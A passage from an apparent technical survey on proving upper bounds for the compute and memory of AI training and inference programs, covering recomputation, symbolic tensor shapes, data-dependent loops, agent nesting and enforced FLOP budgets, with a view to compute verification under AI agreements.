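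| Multimodal predictor | A 7-billion-parameter model on up to eight GPUs | 8.7% and 13% in two settings |
| PrismLLM | Models with 235 billion to 1 trillion parameters on up to 2,048 GPUs | Below 0.01% |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the tools predict different quantities. Shi and colleagues compared their estimates with all the memory in use on the GPU. Jia and colleagues used a PyTorch figure that counts the memory allocated to tensors, but not the memory PyTorch holds unused or the memory taken by the GPU's own software. Their result is still impressive, and PrismLLM also reproduced the out-of-memory crashes of the full-size runs. But it achieves this accuracy by running the program, so it is closer to measurement than to static analysis.

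DNNMem's errors show how an incomplete graph makes memory estimates inaccurate. According to Shi and colleagues, its graph contains no information about the optimiser's memory and can't show where the program clears its gradients. Static analysis could capture both by using a graph of the whole training step with a declared schedule.

Formulas can also overestimate peak memory. Dong and colleagues tested Calculon on 20 ways of splitting a model over chips with 64 GiB of memory. All 20 had fit in memory in practice, but Calculon's predictions ruled out seven. For several setups without recomputation, it overestimated the peak by 13 to 29 GiB. After fitting, however, it ranked setups by memory almost perfectly, which is enough for an engineer who only wants to choose between them.

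A memory estimate with a small average error can still be unsafe to use as a limit, because a job crashes whether the estimate is 3% or 30% too low. Shi and colleagues tested this by running jobs a second time with only the estimated amount of memory. xMem's median error was below 10% for each of the 22 models, but for seven of them its estimates failed the test more than a fifth of the time.

Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues doubt that a few early steps are representative, because memory use may peak later, for instance when the program accumulates gradients over several batches. Shi and colleagues argue that memory use settles by the second or third step. This is true for a fixed graph that repeats the same schedule, but a job that later switches to longer sequences has a different graph, which three early steps can't cover.

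Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict the range a job's memory use would fall into. The predictions were right for up to 97% of simple networks and for 82–87% of image models and transformers, but they generalized poorly to well-known models outside the training data. The same job can need different amounts of memory on different GPUs, so a bound has to be stated for a specific GPU and software version.

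### How recomputation saves memory

If the activations don't fit, the program can discard most of them and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. The usual method, called activation checkpointing, divides the layers into segments:

1. During the forward pass, the program saves only the input of each segment, called a checkpoint, and discards the other activations.
2. When the backward pass reaches a segment, the program runs that segment forward again from its checkpoint and saves the activations this time.
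3. It uses them to compute the segment's gradients, then discards them and moves to the segment before.

In 2016, Tianqi Chen and colleagues published a rule for choosing the segment length. Suppose a model has n layers and each checkpoint takes as much memory as one layer's activations. With k layers per segment, the program holds n/k checkpoints and the activations of k layers. The total, n/k + k, is smallest when k = √n, which gives 2√n. A model with 100 layers would need enough memory for the activations of 20 layers instead of 100.

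In a transformer, a layer's input is much smaller than the activations the layer saves, so the square-root rule's assumption doesn't hold. If a checkpoint has size c and a layer's activations have size L, the total is nc/k + kL, and the best k is √(nc/L). In the example transformer, c is one sixteenth of L and n is 32, so the best k is √2. Segments of one or two layers both need about 0.8 GB per sequence, compared with 8.6 GB without recomputation. Segments of six layers, roughly what the square-root rule suggests, would need about 1.7 GB. The extra arithmetic is about the same for all three segment lengths, because the program reruns every layer once.

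*Checkmate* (2019) replaced such rules with a search for the best plan. It divides the run into stages and uses a solver to choose, for each tensor and stage, whether to keep the tensor and whether to recompute it. The solver minimises the compute used for recomputation within a given memory limit. This works for graphs of any shape and accounts for some operators needing more compute than others. Finding the exact optimum can take a very long time, so *Checkmate* also offers a faster approximation. A checker can verify the plan in one pass, whichever method produced it.

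Programmers often mark by hand the layers to recompute, but tools can also choose them. Liu and colleagues first search for a good way to split the model over the chips, then for a recomputation plan that fits in the remaining memory. XLA has its own recomputation step, and a programmer can make it save more memory by setting a memory limit below the chip's capacity.

Jia and colleagues measured the trade-off between memory and time on a large training job. Recomputation lowered the peak from 133.76 GB to 98.13 GB and lengthened each training step from 5.62 to 7.07 seconds, or 26%. Moving the optimiser's data to the host computer's memory lowered the peak only to 112.07 GB and lengthened the step to 11.98 seconds. Recomputation also adds FLOPs, whereas moving data takes time but adds none.

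### The extra FLOPs and where they appear

Recomputing the whole forward pass raises training compute from the equivalent of about three forward passes to four. For the example transformer, the total rises by a third, from 8.53 × 10²² to 1.14 × 10²³ FLOPs.

The exact FLOP count depends on what the program recomputes. The backward pass doesn't require recomputing each layer's last matrix product, because the next layer's input is already a checkpoint. The vocabulary scores don't have to be recomputed either. A program that skips both recomputes only 68% of the forward pass, for a total of 1.05 × 10²³ FLOPs.

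In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how inspectors could check a data centre for forbidden training runs. Under what they call compute accounting, the data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and shows that too little time is left over for such a run. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

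That figure is an illustration, not a measurement, and it is on the high side. One full recomputation gives a factor of 1.33, and a factor of 1.5 would mean repeating the forward pass one and a half times. But even a gap of a third would be a problem for the register. If the declaration leaves out recomputation, an inspector can't tell whether the extra 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs were repeated work or a second, undeclared training run. (Whether a legal threshold counts repeated work is a separate question.)

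The extra work shows up in some versions of the graph and not in others:

| Who adds the recomputation | Where it first appears |
|---|---|
| The programmer, by marking layers | The training graph, once the framework has added the backward pass |
| The compiler, to fit the chip's memory | The compiled graph |
| The author of a fused kernel | Inside the kernel, so a count needs a formula that includes it |

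Recomputation does not appear in a graph of the forward pass, where a developer would normally start when calculating a model's FLOPs. The compiler can also remove recomputation, because one of its standard rewrites merges duplicate calculations. The program would then store the activations instead of recomputing them, which would lower the FLOPs and raise the peak memory. To prevent this, frameworks have to tell the compiler not to merge the duplicates.

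The memory and compute bounds in a proof therefore have to come from the same version of the program. Otherwise the developer of the example transformer could quote 0.8 GB of activations per sequence from the version with recomputation and 8.53 × 10²² FLOPs from the version without it, even though neither version meets both figures. A checker can prevent this by reading a single declared schedule that lists every repeated operator as a separate step, and adding up its FLOPs and live memory in the same pass.

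## Tensor sizes unknown until the run

The graph of a language model usually leaves the batch size b and the sequence length s open, because the length of a prompt can't be known in advance. Both sizes become known when the input arrives, before any arithmetic starts. Other sizes depend on the values inside a tensor. For example, the operator Nonzero lists the positions of all nonzero entries, and the length of that list is unknown until the operator has run. The same is true of the number of tokens that pass a filter.

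Niu, Agrawal and Ren (2024), in *SoD²*, sorted 150 operators of the ONNX exchange format by what determines the shape of the result:

| What determines the shape | Examples |
|---|---|
| Input shapes, which also determine the values | Shape, EyeLike |
| Input shapes | Matrix product, convolution, ReLU |
| Input shapes and some input values | Reshape, Range, TopK |
| Only running the operator | Nonzero, If, Loop |

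An operator can move to an easier class. For example, Upsample enlarges an image by a factor it reads from one of its inputs, but if that factor is a constant in the graph, the image's shape is enough to determine the output shape.

### From symbols to a polynomial

A compiler can give each open size a symbol and work out every later shape in terms of it. In an example from JAX's *Shape polymorphism*, a program joins an a × b tensor to a copy of itself, and the result has shape a × 2b. Once all the shapes are expressions in the symbols, so are the FLOP counts. One layer of the example transformer, with width d and 32 attention heads, gives the following:

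| Operators | Shape of result | Forward FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Four attention matrices | b × s × d each | 8bsd² |
| Attention scores | b × 32 × s × s | 2bs²d |
| Weighted averages | b × s × d | 2bs²d |
| Feed-forward, expanding | b × s × 4d | 8bsd² |
| Feed-forward, shrinking | b × s × d | 8bsd² |

The cost of the layer is the sum of the last column:

F(b, s) = 24bsd² + 4bs²d

(A sound bound also needs terms for the small operators.)

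Both terms are positive, so F is largest when b and s are at their maximums. If a server accepts up to 64 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, the bound is 5.72 × 10¹³ FLOPs per layer. This is the case where 64 users all send text of the maximum length at once.

Servers often limit the total number of tokens as well. *Ragged Paged Attention* (2026), which describes an attention kernel for Google's TPUs, requires whoever starts the server to declare a maximum number of tokens and a maximum number of sequences. Suppose a batch holds at most T tokens in total and no sequence is longer than S. Each token takes 24d² FLOPs in the weight matrices and at most 4Sd in attention, so

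F ≤ T(24d² + 4Sd)

This holds even if the sequences have different lengths. With T = 16,384 and S = 2,048, the bound is 7.15 × 10¹² FLOPs, an eighth of the first bound. The table shows how far each bound exceeds the FLOPs needed for three permitted batches.

| Batch | FLOPs per layer | Bound from b and s | Bound from T and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 sequences of 2,048 tokens | 7.15 × 10¹² | 8.0 times too high | Exact |
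| 64 sequences of 256 tokens | 6.67 × 10¹² | 8.6 times | 1.07 times |
| 16 sequences of 256 tokens | 1.67 × 10¹² | 34 times | 4.3 times |

For a batch that fills the token limit, the second bound is never more than 8.3% too high, because attention adds at most S/(6d), or one twelfth, to the compute for the weight matrices. With contexts of up to 131,072 tokens, attention could add up to 5.3 times the compute for the weight matrices, and a full batch of short sequences could require as little as a sixth of the bound. The developer would then do better to declare separate limits for long and short sequences.

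Memory can be simpler to bound, because with fused attention the activations stored for training grow in proportion to the number of tokens, so a limit on tokens is enough. Any batch of 16,384 tokens needs the same 69 GB as eight full sequences.

*Streaming Tensor Programs* (Sohn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates such expressions automatically for chips that pass data directly between many small compute and memory units. The tool adds up each operator's on-chip memory and its traffic to off-chip memory. Sizes that depend on the data stay in the total as symbols, and the programmer can substitute numbers for them or measure them in a simulator.

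### Comparing sizes to plan memory

To plan memory, a compiler has to decide which tensors can reuse a block that held an earlier tensor. If the sizes are symbols, each decision has to hold for every permitted value. A block of 2n numbers always has room for an n × 2 tensor. But without fused attention, the scores in the example transformer have 32bs² entries, while the previous layer's expanded feed-forward vectors have 16,384bs. The scores fit into the block that held those vectors only if s is at most 512, so the compiler can't plan to reuse it unless somebody declares that limit.

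JAX stops with an error when a comparison such as a ≥ b could be true or false depending on the sizes. The programmer can add a constraint that resolves the comparison, but JAX can infer only some of what follows from a constraint. From a ≥ b + 8 it can infer that a − b ≥ 8, but not that a ≥ 9, even though every size is at least 1.

*Relax* (Lai, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a compiler that reuses a memory block when it can prove two size expressions equal. In the paper's example, four intermediate tensors share two blocks. If the developer also declares upper limits, such as the longest context, the compiler can reserve all the blocks before the run. In tests on Llama 3 8B, this planning reduced activation memory from 192.7 to 149.7 MiB for a series of prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, and from 150.0 to 88.2 MiB when the model generated text in batches of 1 to 64. Reserving space for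 the largest input took less memory than allocating it as needed because the version without a plan kept allocating new blocks whenever the shapes changed.

Even when a compiler can't show that two sizes are equal, it can often show that one is larger. *BladeDISC++* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two tensors of 11,008·S₁ and 1,024·S₀ entries. A reshape elsewhere in the graph implies that S₀ = 12·S₁, so the second tensor has 12,288·S₁ entries and is always larger. BladeDISC++ uses such comparisons to choose the order of the operators. When it can't tell which size is larger, it uses a heuristic that keeps tensors in memory as briefly as possible. The heuristic may choose an order that wastes memory, but a bound calculated for that order is still sound.

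Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2 on a 40 GB GPU, using texts of about 100 to 3,000 characters. They compared BladeDISC++ with an older version of the compiler, which they ran both with tensor sizes left open and with every text padded to a power-of-two length.

| Sequences per batch | Older version, open sizes | Older version, padded | BladeDISC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 38.20 GiB | 35.75 GiB | 35.76 GiB |
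| 16 | Out of memory | 37.71 GiB | 37.89 GiB |
| 18 | Out of memory | 38.92 GiB | 39.18 GiB |

BladeDISC++ needed almost the same amount of memory as the padded version and trained 10–12% faster. But part of the memory saving comes from recomputation it selects during the run. It prepares the code for each possible recomputation in advance and runs that code only when memory is about to run out. A FLOP bound would have to include every recomputation that might happen, even if most runs need few of them.

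SoD² also infers an operator's input shape from its output shape where it can. On ten models, it used 27% to 88% less memory than four other systems that run models with changing tensor shapes.

More recent work mainly uses symbols to avoid recompiling. Collins, Brandon and colleagues (2026), in *DLCB*, describe an NVIDIA compiler in which each operator adds equations between sizes. For example, a matrix product requires the inner sizes of its two inputs to match. A solver simplifies the equations, and a small program on the CPU checks whatever remains before each kernel starts. This program also computes the sizes that the system uses to calculate how much temporary memory to allocate. The result comes in time to refuse a batch that won't fit, but only after a scheduler has placed the job.

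The median compile time in Collins and colleagues' tests was 0.84 seconds, compared with 9.4 seconds for PyTorch's compiler. The models ran at 0.92 times the speed of uncompiled PyTorch with open sizes and 1.10 times with fixed ones. Wen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in PyTorch. Compiling separately for each of four new sizes took a total of 2.53 seconds, while compiling once with a symbol for the size took 0.76 seconds. The shared kernel was 3–11% slower.

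### Sizes that depend on values

Suppose a program filters a batch of 16,384 tokens and sends the remaining m tokens through a layer of the example transformer. A filter can't add tokens, so m is at most 16,384 and the bound for the layer is still 7.15 × 10¹² FLOPs. If only a tenth of the tokens remain, the bound is at least ten times too high. Other operators have no such limit on their output size. Range, for example, produces a list whose length depends on its input values, which could be anything. According to PyTorch's *Dynamic Shapes Core Concepts* (2025), the default range for a size that depends on data is zero to infinity.

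The developer can declare a smaller maximum and have the program check it. With a limit of 4,096 survivors, the bound for the layer falls to 1.79 × 10¹² FLOPs, but the program stops if more tokens survive. Relax's construct for this gives the unknown size a new symbol and inserts a check that the tensor has the declared shape. PyTorch's torch._check function adds a runtime assertion and also passes the asserted condition to the compiler for its symbolic reasoning. A lower limit tightens the bound but makes more legitimate runs fail.

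Padding tensors to a declared maximum size avoids those failures as long as the data fits. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Voznesensky and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run PyTorch on Google's TPUs in which the developer declares a maximum for each unknown size and the compiler builds one program for those maximums. This feature is still in development and off by default. The program fills the unused part of each tensor with values that don't affect the result, such as zeros in a sum, and runs every operation over the whole tensor. A bound computed at the declared maximums is therefore exact, but only because a short input takes as much compute and memory as the longest one allowed.

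A compromise is to compile for a few sizes, called buckets, and pad each input to the next one up. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026) lists padding, buckets and recompiling for every length as the choices for programs that use the chip's direct compile path, which rejects open sizes. For a single sequence of 300 tokens in the example transformer, they compare as follows:

| Method | Tokens processed | FLOPs per layer | Compared with the work needed |
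|---|---|---|---|
| Recompile for each length | 300 | 1.22 × 10¹¹ | 1.0 times |
| Buckets at powers of two | 512 | 2.10 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 times |
| Pad to the maximum | 2,048 | 8.93 × 10¹¹ | 7.3 times |

If the sequence can have any length up to 2,048 tokens, all three methods have the same bound of 8.93 × 10¹¹ FLOPs before the input arrives. Buckets reduce the work the chip does and give a tighter bound once the length is known. Their worst case is a sequence of 1,025 tokens, which takes 2.1 times the necessary work.

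Recompiling wastes no arithmetic on the chip but can take far longer than the run itself. When Niu and colleagues gave a speech model a new input size on a phone's GPU, allocating memory alone took 73 seconds, and the model then ran in 1.2 seconds. If a size depends on values computed during the run, such as the number of tokens sent to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model, the program would also have to pause mid-run to recompile.

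### When a checked bound is still a proof

Even when a bound relies on a check during the run, an analyst can prove beforehand, without seeing any data, that every run either stays within the bound or stops at the check. The check only compares a size with a limit, so the program doesn't have to count operations as it would if it were measuring the run. The proof doesn't guarantee that the job will finish.

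A size check must run before the work it limits. If the number of elements that pass a filter is known only after the filter runs, the bound has to include the filter and everything before it. Sizes that come with the input can be checked earlier. The language in *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) reports a shape mismatch before the tensor computation starts, so a failed run wastes little computation.

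A failed check must also end the run. PyTorch's compiler often uses guards, which are conditions under which a compiled graph is valid. If it compiles a function for inputs above 5 and the next input is 4, the guard fails, and PyTorch compiles another version and continues the run. A bound for the first version does not apply to the second. The analyst would have to bound every version that PyTorch might compile, or replace the guard with an assertion that stops the program.

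Finally, the check has to be in the program that runs. vLLM, a widely used system for serving language models, drops the guards that PyTorch's compiler adds because it assumes that none of them restricts the graph to particular sizes. Its documentation tells users how to debug the errors that follow when this assumption is wrong. In 2025 PyTorch's developers planned to fix vLLM's "dynamic shapes soundness issues" (*Guard-Free Dynamic Shapes*, 2025) by capturing graphs that need no guards on these sizes. Such graphs used to run more slowly, but PyTorch's *Unbacked Dynamic Shapes Shouldn't Be Slower* (2026) reports that they now match the speed of guarded ones on more than 30 vLLM models. That removes the main practical reason to prefer guards. Graphs without guards are also easier to bound, because one version covers every permitted size.

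Mistakes in the symbolic reasoning matter less if the analyst computes the bound from the final graph. JAX's equality test, for example, is unsound, according to its documentation. The test treats an unknown size b as different from 1, although b could be 1, so an exported program may contain the wrong branch for that case. The program would then give a wrong answer, but a bound on the exported graph would still hold because that is the graph that runs.

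## Loops and branches that depend on data

A tensor size usually has a maximum, or the developer can declare one. A loop that runs until its data meet some condition may have no maximum number of passes, and the best-known impossibility results in computer science apply to such loops.

### What undecidability rules out

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose such a method existed. Then we could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses the method to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. If it would, D loops forever; otherwise, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so the method can't exist.

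The number of steps in a run has a finite bound exactly when the run stops. A method that found a bound whenever one exists, and correctly reported when none does, would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no method can do.

With a fixed limit, however, anyone can find out whether a run takes more than 10²⁶ steps by running it for 10²⁶ steps. This is measurement, not static analysis, and takes as much compute as the job. If only FLOPs count towards the limit, even this can fail, because a program may run forever without reaching the limit. For example, a Python program could search the whole numbers for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and train a model only if it finds one. The program would never perform a FLOP, but to know that in advance, a checker would have to prove the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

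Rice's theorem (1953) extends Turing's result to every question about what a program computes, except questions with the same answer for all programs. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover operation counts, because two programs can compute the same function with different numbers of operations, as Strassen's method shows. The theorem is a bigger obstacle to guarantees about a model's behavior than to limits on compute.

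Real machines have finite memory, so in principle someone could list every state a machine can be in and check whether a program ever repeats one. This is impractical because a chip with 80 GB of memory has about 2 to the power of 640 billion possible states.

### Programs that always have a bound

A checker can still be sound if it may return "don't know", or if it accepts only programs in a language where every program stops. *Cost Analysis for Import and Export Using an Abstract Machine* (2024) gives a cost formula for each construct of a small language, and only the while loop's formula contains an unknown, the number of passes. A for loop avoids this unknown because its number of passes is fixed before it starts. Without while loops, however, the language could no longer express every possible computation.

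Few AI programs need that generality. A developer can add a counter to a while loop so that it continues only while its test succeeds and the count is below some limit K. The new program gives the same result whenever the original stops within K passes.

Sometimes a limit on the input is enough to bound a loop. Dall'Olio analyses a loop in which a counter starts at an unknown value R and rises by 2 in each pass until it reaches 13. The loop makes at most (13 − R)/2 passes, rounded up, or none if R is 13 or more. If R can be any negative number, this gives no numerical bound, but if R is at least 0, the loop makes at most 7 passes. Each pass takes four instructions and the last test takes one, so the loop then takes at most 29 instructions.

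*LLTA* (2026), a tool that calculates how long C programs can take to run, counts the passes through simple loops automatically. For every other loop, the programmer writes an annotation above the loop giving the minimum and maximum number of passes, and the tool warns about any loop without a limit. These annotations are assumptions, and some of those Dall'Olio checked were wrong. A counter in the code is safer because it enforces the limit.

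Petrie and Aarne left open how much these limitations matter for AI workloads. The limitations seem to matter very little for programs that developers write themselves. Most of the loops that CrossCheck could not handle had a variable with no stated range, and a developer can usually supply that range. The harder problem is that a bound high enough for every legitimate run may be far above what most runs need.

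### How JAX, PyTorch and XLA represent control flow

| Construct | JAX | PyTorch | XLA | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | cond | torch.cond | Conditional | Cost of the more expensive branch |
| Loop of fixed length | scan | Usually a Python loop, copied out pass by pass | While, or copies of the body | Length × body |
| Loop until a test fails | while_loop | while_loop | While | None without a limit on passes |

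(The bounds leave out the cost of the tests.)

In JAX, a scan applies a function to each slice of an array in turn, so the length of the array fixes the number of passes. A fori_loop counts from one number to another. According to JAX's source code, it becomes a scan if the number of passes is known when JAX traces the program, and a while_loop otherwise.

JAX translates a scan into a single XLA While, the same construct it uses for while_loop. The scan's length is explicit in JAX's own graph, but in XLA it appears only in a test that compares a counter with a constant. A checker can recover the length with a ranking potential or read it from the JAX graph. An ordinary Python loop leaves no length to recover because JAX copies its body once per pass, but a long loop produces a very large program.

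PyTorch's while_loop records the test and the body as two separate graphs. The version in *while_loop.py* was a prototype that worked only for inference. Its example loop adds 1 to a counter that starts at 0, and continues while the counter is below 10. A checker could derive the limit of ten passes from the two graphs. If the loop instead ran until a tensor stopped changing, the graphs would contain no such limit.

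The loop body must return tensors of the same shapes it received, so in most loops every pass uses the same amount of compute and memory. But PyTorch allows the body to create temporary tensors whose size depends on the data, and that size also needs a limit. A newer version of PyTorch also lets a loop carry integers, but treats their final values as unknown. If a later tensor takes its size from one of them, the developer has to declare a maximum for it.

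Fixed shapes make memory easier to bound than compute. Each pass of an inference loop can reuse the memory of the one before, so the loop can have a proven memory limit even if the number of passes has no known limit. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a model that solves puzzles by applying the same layers repeatedly. Raising the number of layer evaluations from 1,872 to 24,960 raises the compute from 1.27 to 17.0 trillion FLOPs, but the state carried between passes stays at 582.8 KiB. In training, memory normally grows with the number of passes because the backward pass needs activations from all of them. JAX can't compute a backward pass through a while_loop.

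JAX's cond runs only one branch, so the larger of the two branches' FLOP counts is a valid bound. But programmers often use vmap to apply a function to a whole batch. If the choice of branch can differ between items in the batch, JAX replaces cond with select, which needs the results of both branches. For the program that scores either digits or letters, this raises the bound from 26,542,080 to 26,869,760 FLOPs. The checker should therefore apply the rule for branches after vmap, when the choice between cond and select is settled.

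### Counters and unknown trip counts

d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, describe a counter that follows these rules for JAX programs. It reads JAX's traced graph, multiplies the body of a scan by the number of passes, and charges a conditional for its more expensive branch. If a Python loop calls a compiled function repeatedly, the counter adds the function's cost at every call, so the cost of a call comes from the graph but the number of calls comes from the run.

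Their PyTorch counter instead records operations as they execute, so it counts a branch only if that branch runs. The two counters could therefore give different totals for equivalent programs. The JAX figure is safer for a limit, though the PyTorch figure is closer to the work done. d'Hondt and colleagues give no rule for a while loop of unknown length.

Compilers often assume a trip count, or number of iterations, for such loops. LLVM's *[SLP] Loop aware cost model/tree building* describes a cost model that multiplies the cost of a loop's operations by its trip count, using a default when the count is unknown. Elsewhere in LLVM, the default in *LoopCacheAnalysis.cpp* is 100. An assumed count can be good enough for a compiler, which mainly needs to know which of two versions of a program is faster. XLA uses its GPU cost model for a similar purpose. According to thomasjoerg, in *Cost Models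 in XLA GPU*, the compiler adds up the costs of operations to decide which ones to fuse, and the model is useful for this even though some of its predictions are off by nearly a factor of ten.

A default trip count can make a compute limit meaningless. Suppose the example transformer trains for 500,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, and each step takes 1.71 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The full run takes 8.53 × 10²² FLOPs, but a counter that assumed one pass through the training loop would count only the FLOPs for a single step. With a default of 100 passes, the total would still be 5,000 times too low.

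It is safer to use the tool to count the compute for one pass and then multiply by the number of passes separately. For models that repeat a simple update many times, *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) takes the FLOPs of a single step from XLA's cost analysis and multiplies them by the number of steps.

### Training and text generation

Most training runs have a fixed number of steps, so the bound is that number times the compute per step. Stopping early because the model has stopped improving only lowers the total. Hardware failures can raise it, because the job returns to its last saved copy and repeats the steps since then. If the example job saves a copy every 100 steps and may restart at most 500 times, it repeats at most 50,000 steps, which adds 10% to the bound.

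A language model generates text one token at a time until it produces a special token that marks the end. When that happens depends on the prompt and the values of all the parameters, so it can't be determined from the shapes in the graph. Without a maximum length, the loop might never end.

The usual program caches the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens, so each token goes through the model only once. According to *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), generating d tokens after a prompt of p tokens requires attention between pd + d(d + 1)/2 pairs of tokens. The prompt itself adds p(p + 1)/2 pairs, for a total of (p + d)(p + d + 1)/2.

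In the example transformer, each pair takes 524,288 FLOPs over all 32 layers. The weight matrices take 12.9 billion FLOPs per token, and scoring the vocabulary takes 262 million for each generated token. The total for one answer is approximately

G(p, d) = 1.288 × 10¹⁰ (p + d) + 262,144 (p + d)(p + d + 1) + 2.62 × 10⁸ d

This slightly overcounts, because the last token doesn't have to go back through the model. As before, the formula covers only matrix products.

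A 48-token prompt leaves room for 2,000 more tokens in the 2,048-token context. Any answer therefore takes at most 2.80 × 10¹³ FLOPs.

| Tokens generated | FLOPs | Bound compared with actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.83 × 10¹¹ | 32 times |
| 200 | 3.26 × 10¹² | 8.6 times |
| 1,000 | 1.41 × 10¹³ | 2.0 times |
| 2,000 | 2.80 × 10¹³ | Exact |

If 200 tokens is a typical answer, most runs use less than an eighth of the compute that the bound allows.

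A limit on total tokens tightens the bound here too, as it does for batches. For 1,000 requests with 48-token prompts, the individual bounds add up to 2.80 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. If the server also stops after generating 300,000 tokens in total, the bound falls to 4.95 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, including the prompts, because each token takes at most 14.2 billion FLOPs, even at the end of a full context.

These figures apply only to a program with a cache. Without one, the program would run the whole text through the model again for every new token, so it would process about 2.1 million token positions for a 2,000-token answer instead of 2,048.

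### Early exit, reinforcement learning and agents

Some models use different amounts of computation for different tokens. The model in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) can send a token through the same layers several times and stop early if further passes seem unnecessary. Suppose the limit is three passes, and of 1,000 tokens, 400 make a second pass and 100 of those make a third. The total is 1,500 token passes, but a static bound has to allow for 3,000 because every token could make all three.

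The paper calculates training FLOPs from the average number of passes in the training log, which isn't available before training. To teach the model when to stop, the training program also computes one pass ahead and checks whether that pass would help. This look-ahead takes 20–24% of the training FLOPs, and a bound that covered only the passes the model runs before stopping would omit it.

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many attempts at a problem and then trains on them according to how good they are. Suppose the example transformer performs 1,000 updates, each using 1,024 attempts of at most 2,048 tokens, including the problem. Writing an attempt takes roughly one forward pass per token, and training on it takes the equivalent of three. At 14.2 billion FLOPs per forward pass, the bound is 1.19 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. If the attempts average 512 tokens, the bound is a little over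 four times the compute actually used.

A loop that generates attempts until the model solves the problem has no static bound unless the program limits the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average, but no number of attempts guarantees a success. With a limit of 1,000 attempts, the program would give up on about one such problem in 23,000. If the model can't solve the problem at all, only the limit ends the loop. A bound calculated from the limit includes every failed attempt, while a FLOP log might omit some.

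Agents nest one loop inside another. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching the web or running a program, and reads the result before choosing the next one. If the example transformer takes at most 20 turns and processes a full context from the beginning in each, it needs at most 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. If every turn may also start another agent with the same limits, and those agents may start a third level that can't start any more, there can be 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 agents, and the bound rises to 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Without a limit on the depth, there would be no bound. LLTA has an annotation for the same problem in C functions that call themselves.

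Tools are harder to bound than turns, because a tool can run code that appears nowhere in the model's graph. If the agent writes and runs its own programs, the checker would need to bound programs that don't exist yet. Turing's result applies here, because the agent could write almost any program, including one that no checker can analyse. The practical solution is to set a fixed limit on the time and compute of each tool call and stop the call when it reaches that limit. If the tool uses another company's model, that company has to enforce the limit.

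### Budgets that stop the run

An execution budget applies the same idea to a whole job. A meter such as Flopscope stops the run before any operation that would exceed the budget.

Such a meter bounds the usage of any program, even one that would otherwise run forever. Let B be the budget, u the amount already used and c the cost of the next operation. At the start u is 0, which is no more than B. The meter permits an operation only if u + c ≤ B, so the new total is also at most B. By induction, usage never exceeds B. The proof doesn't depend on what the program is, so it applies equally to a training run and a random sequence of operations.

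The proof assumes that every operation passes through the meter, that the meter never undercounts an operation's compute, and that the program can't change the total. An ordinary software library can't guarantee these conditions against a dishonest user. According to AIcrowd, Flopscope's users can replace its table of operation weights with their own file. Setting the weight of matrix multiplication to zero would leave nearly all of a neural network's compute uncounted. Being able to change the weights is useful for experiments, but an inspector would need a meter that the developer can't adjust.

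A FLOP budget doesn't limit time either. The program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would run forever without using any of its budget, so a shared cluster also needs a time limit.

Combining a budget with a proof makes the meter much simpler. For the example transformer, a checker can prove that one training step takes at most about 1.71 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The meter then only has to count steps and block the next one if the remaining budget is smaller than this bound. It doesn't need to read hardware counters or recognise individual operations. If the step counter is part of the program that the checker has analysed, the proof covers the counter too, and we only have to trust that the chip runs that program.

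### Worst-case and expected cost

A worst-case bound covers the longest permitted run, but someone planning a data centre usually cares more about the expected compute, which is the average over many runs. For a branch inside a loop, *Symbolic Basic Block Profiling for Machine Learning Kernels* (2026) weights the compute of each side by the share of passes in which it runs. If a tenth of the batches contain letters and the rest digits, the digits-or-letters program takes an average of 26,070,221 FLOPs per batch, 1.8% below its worst case.

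The gap can be larger when the number of passes varies. Utpala and colleagues randomly choose the number of passes through their repeated layers at each training step. If each extra pass adds a fraction ρ of a single-pass step's compute, a step with S passes uses 1 + (S − 1)ρ times as much compute as a single-pass step. For a given ρ, the average therefore depends only on the mean of S, which is 6.5 when S is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 12. If ρ were 0.15, an average step would use 1.83 times as much compute as a single-pass step, and a 12-pass step would use 2.65 times as much.

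Over a whole run, these differences nearly cancel out. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its mean. Over a million steps, the probability that the average number of passes exceeds 6.55 is below 10⁻¹⁷. A bound based on 6.55 passes is therefore almost certain to hold, and it is about 31% lower than one based on 12.

This argument works because the program itself draws the numbers from a declared distribution. Computers normally generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so if the developer also declares the seed, a checker can reproduce all million draws and compute the exact total without training the model.

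User requests don't come from a declared distribution. If a million answers had independent lengths between 0 and 2,000 tokens, with a mean of 200, the chance that they averaged more than 210 would be below 10⁻²¹. But the mean comes from past traffic, and it may change when the developer updates the model or users start asking for longer texts. Someone could also flood the server with prompts designed to produce the longest possible answers. Expected resource use is therefore suitable for planning capacity, but a limit that has to hold against a hostile user must be based on the worst case or an enforced budget.

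## Sparsity and mixture-of-experts models

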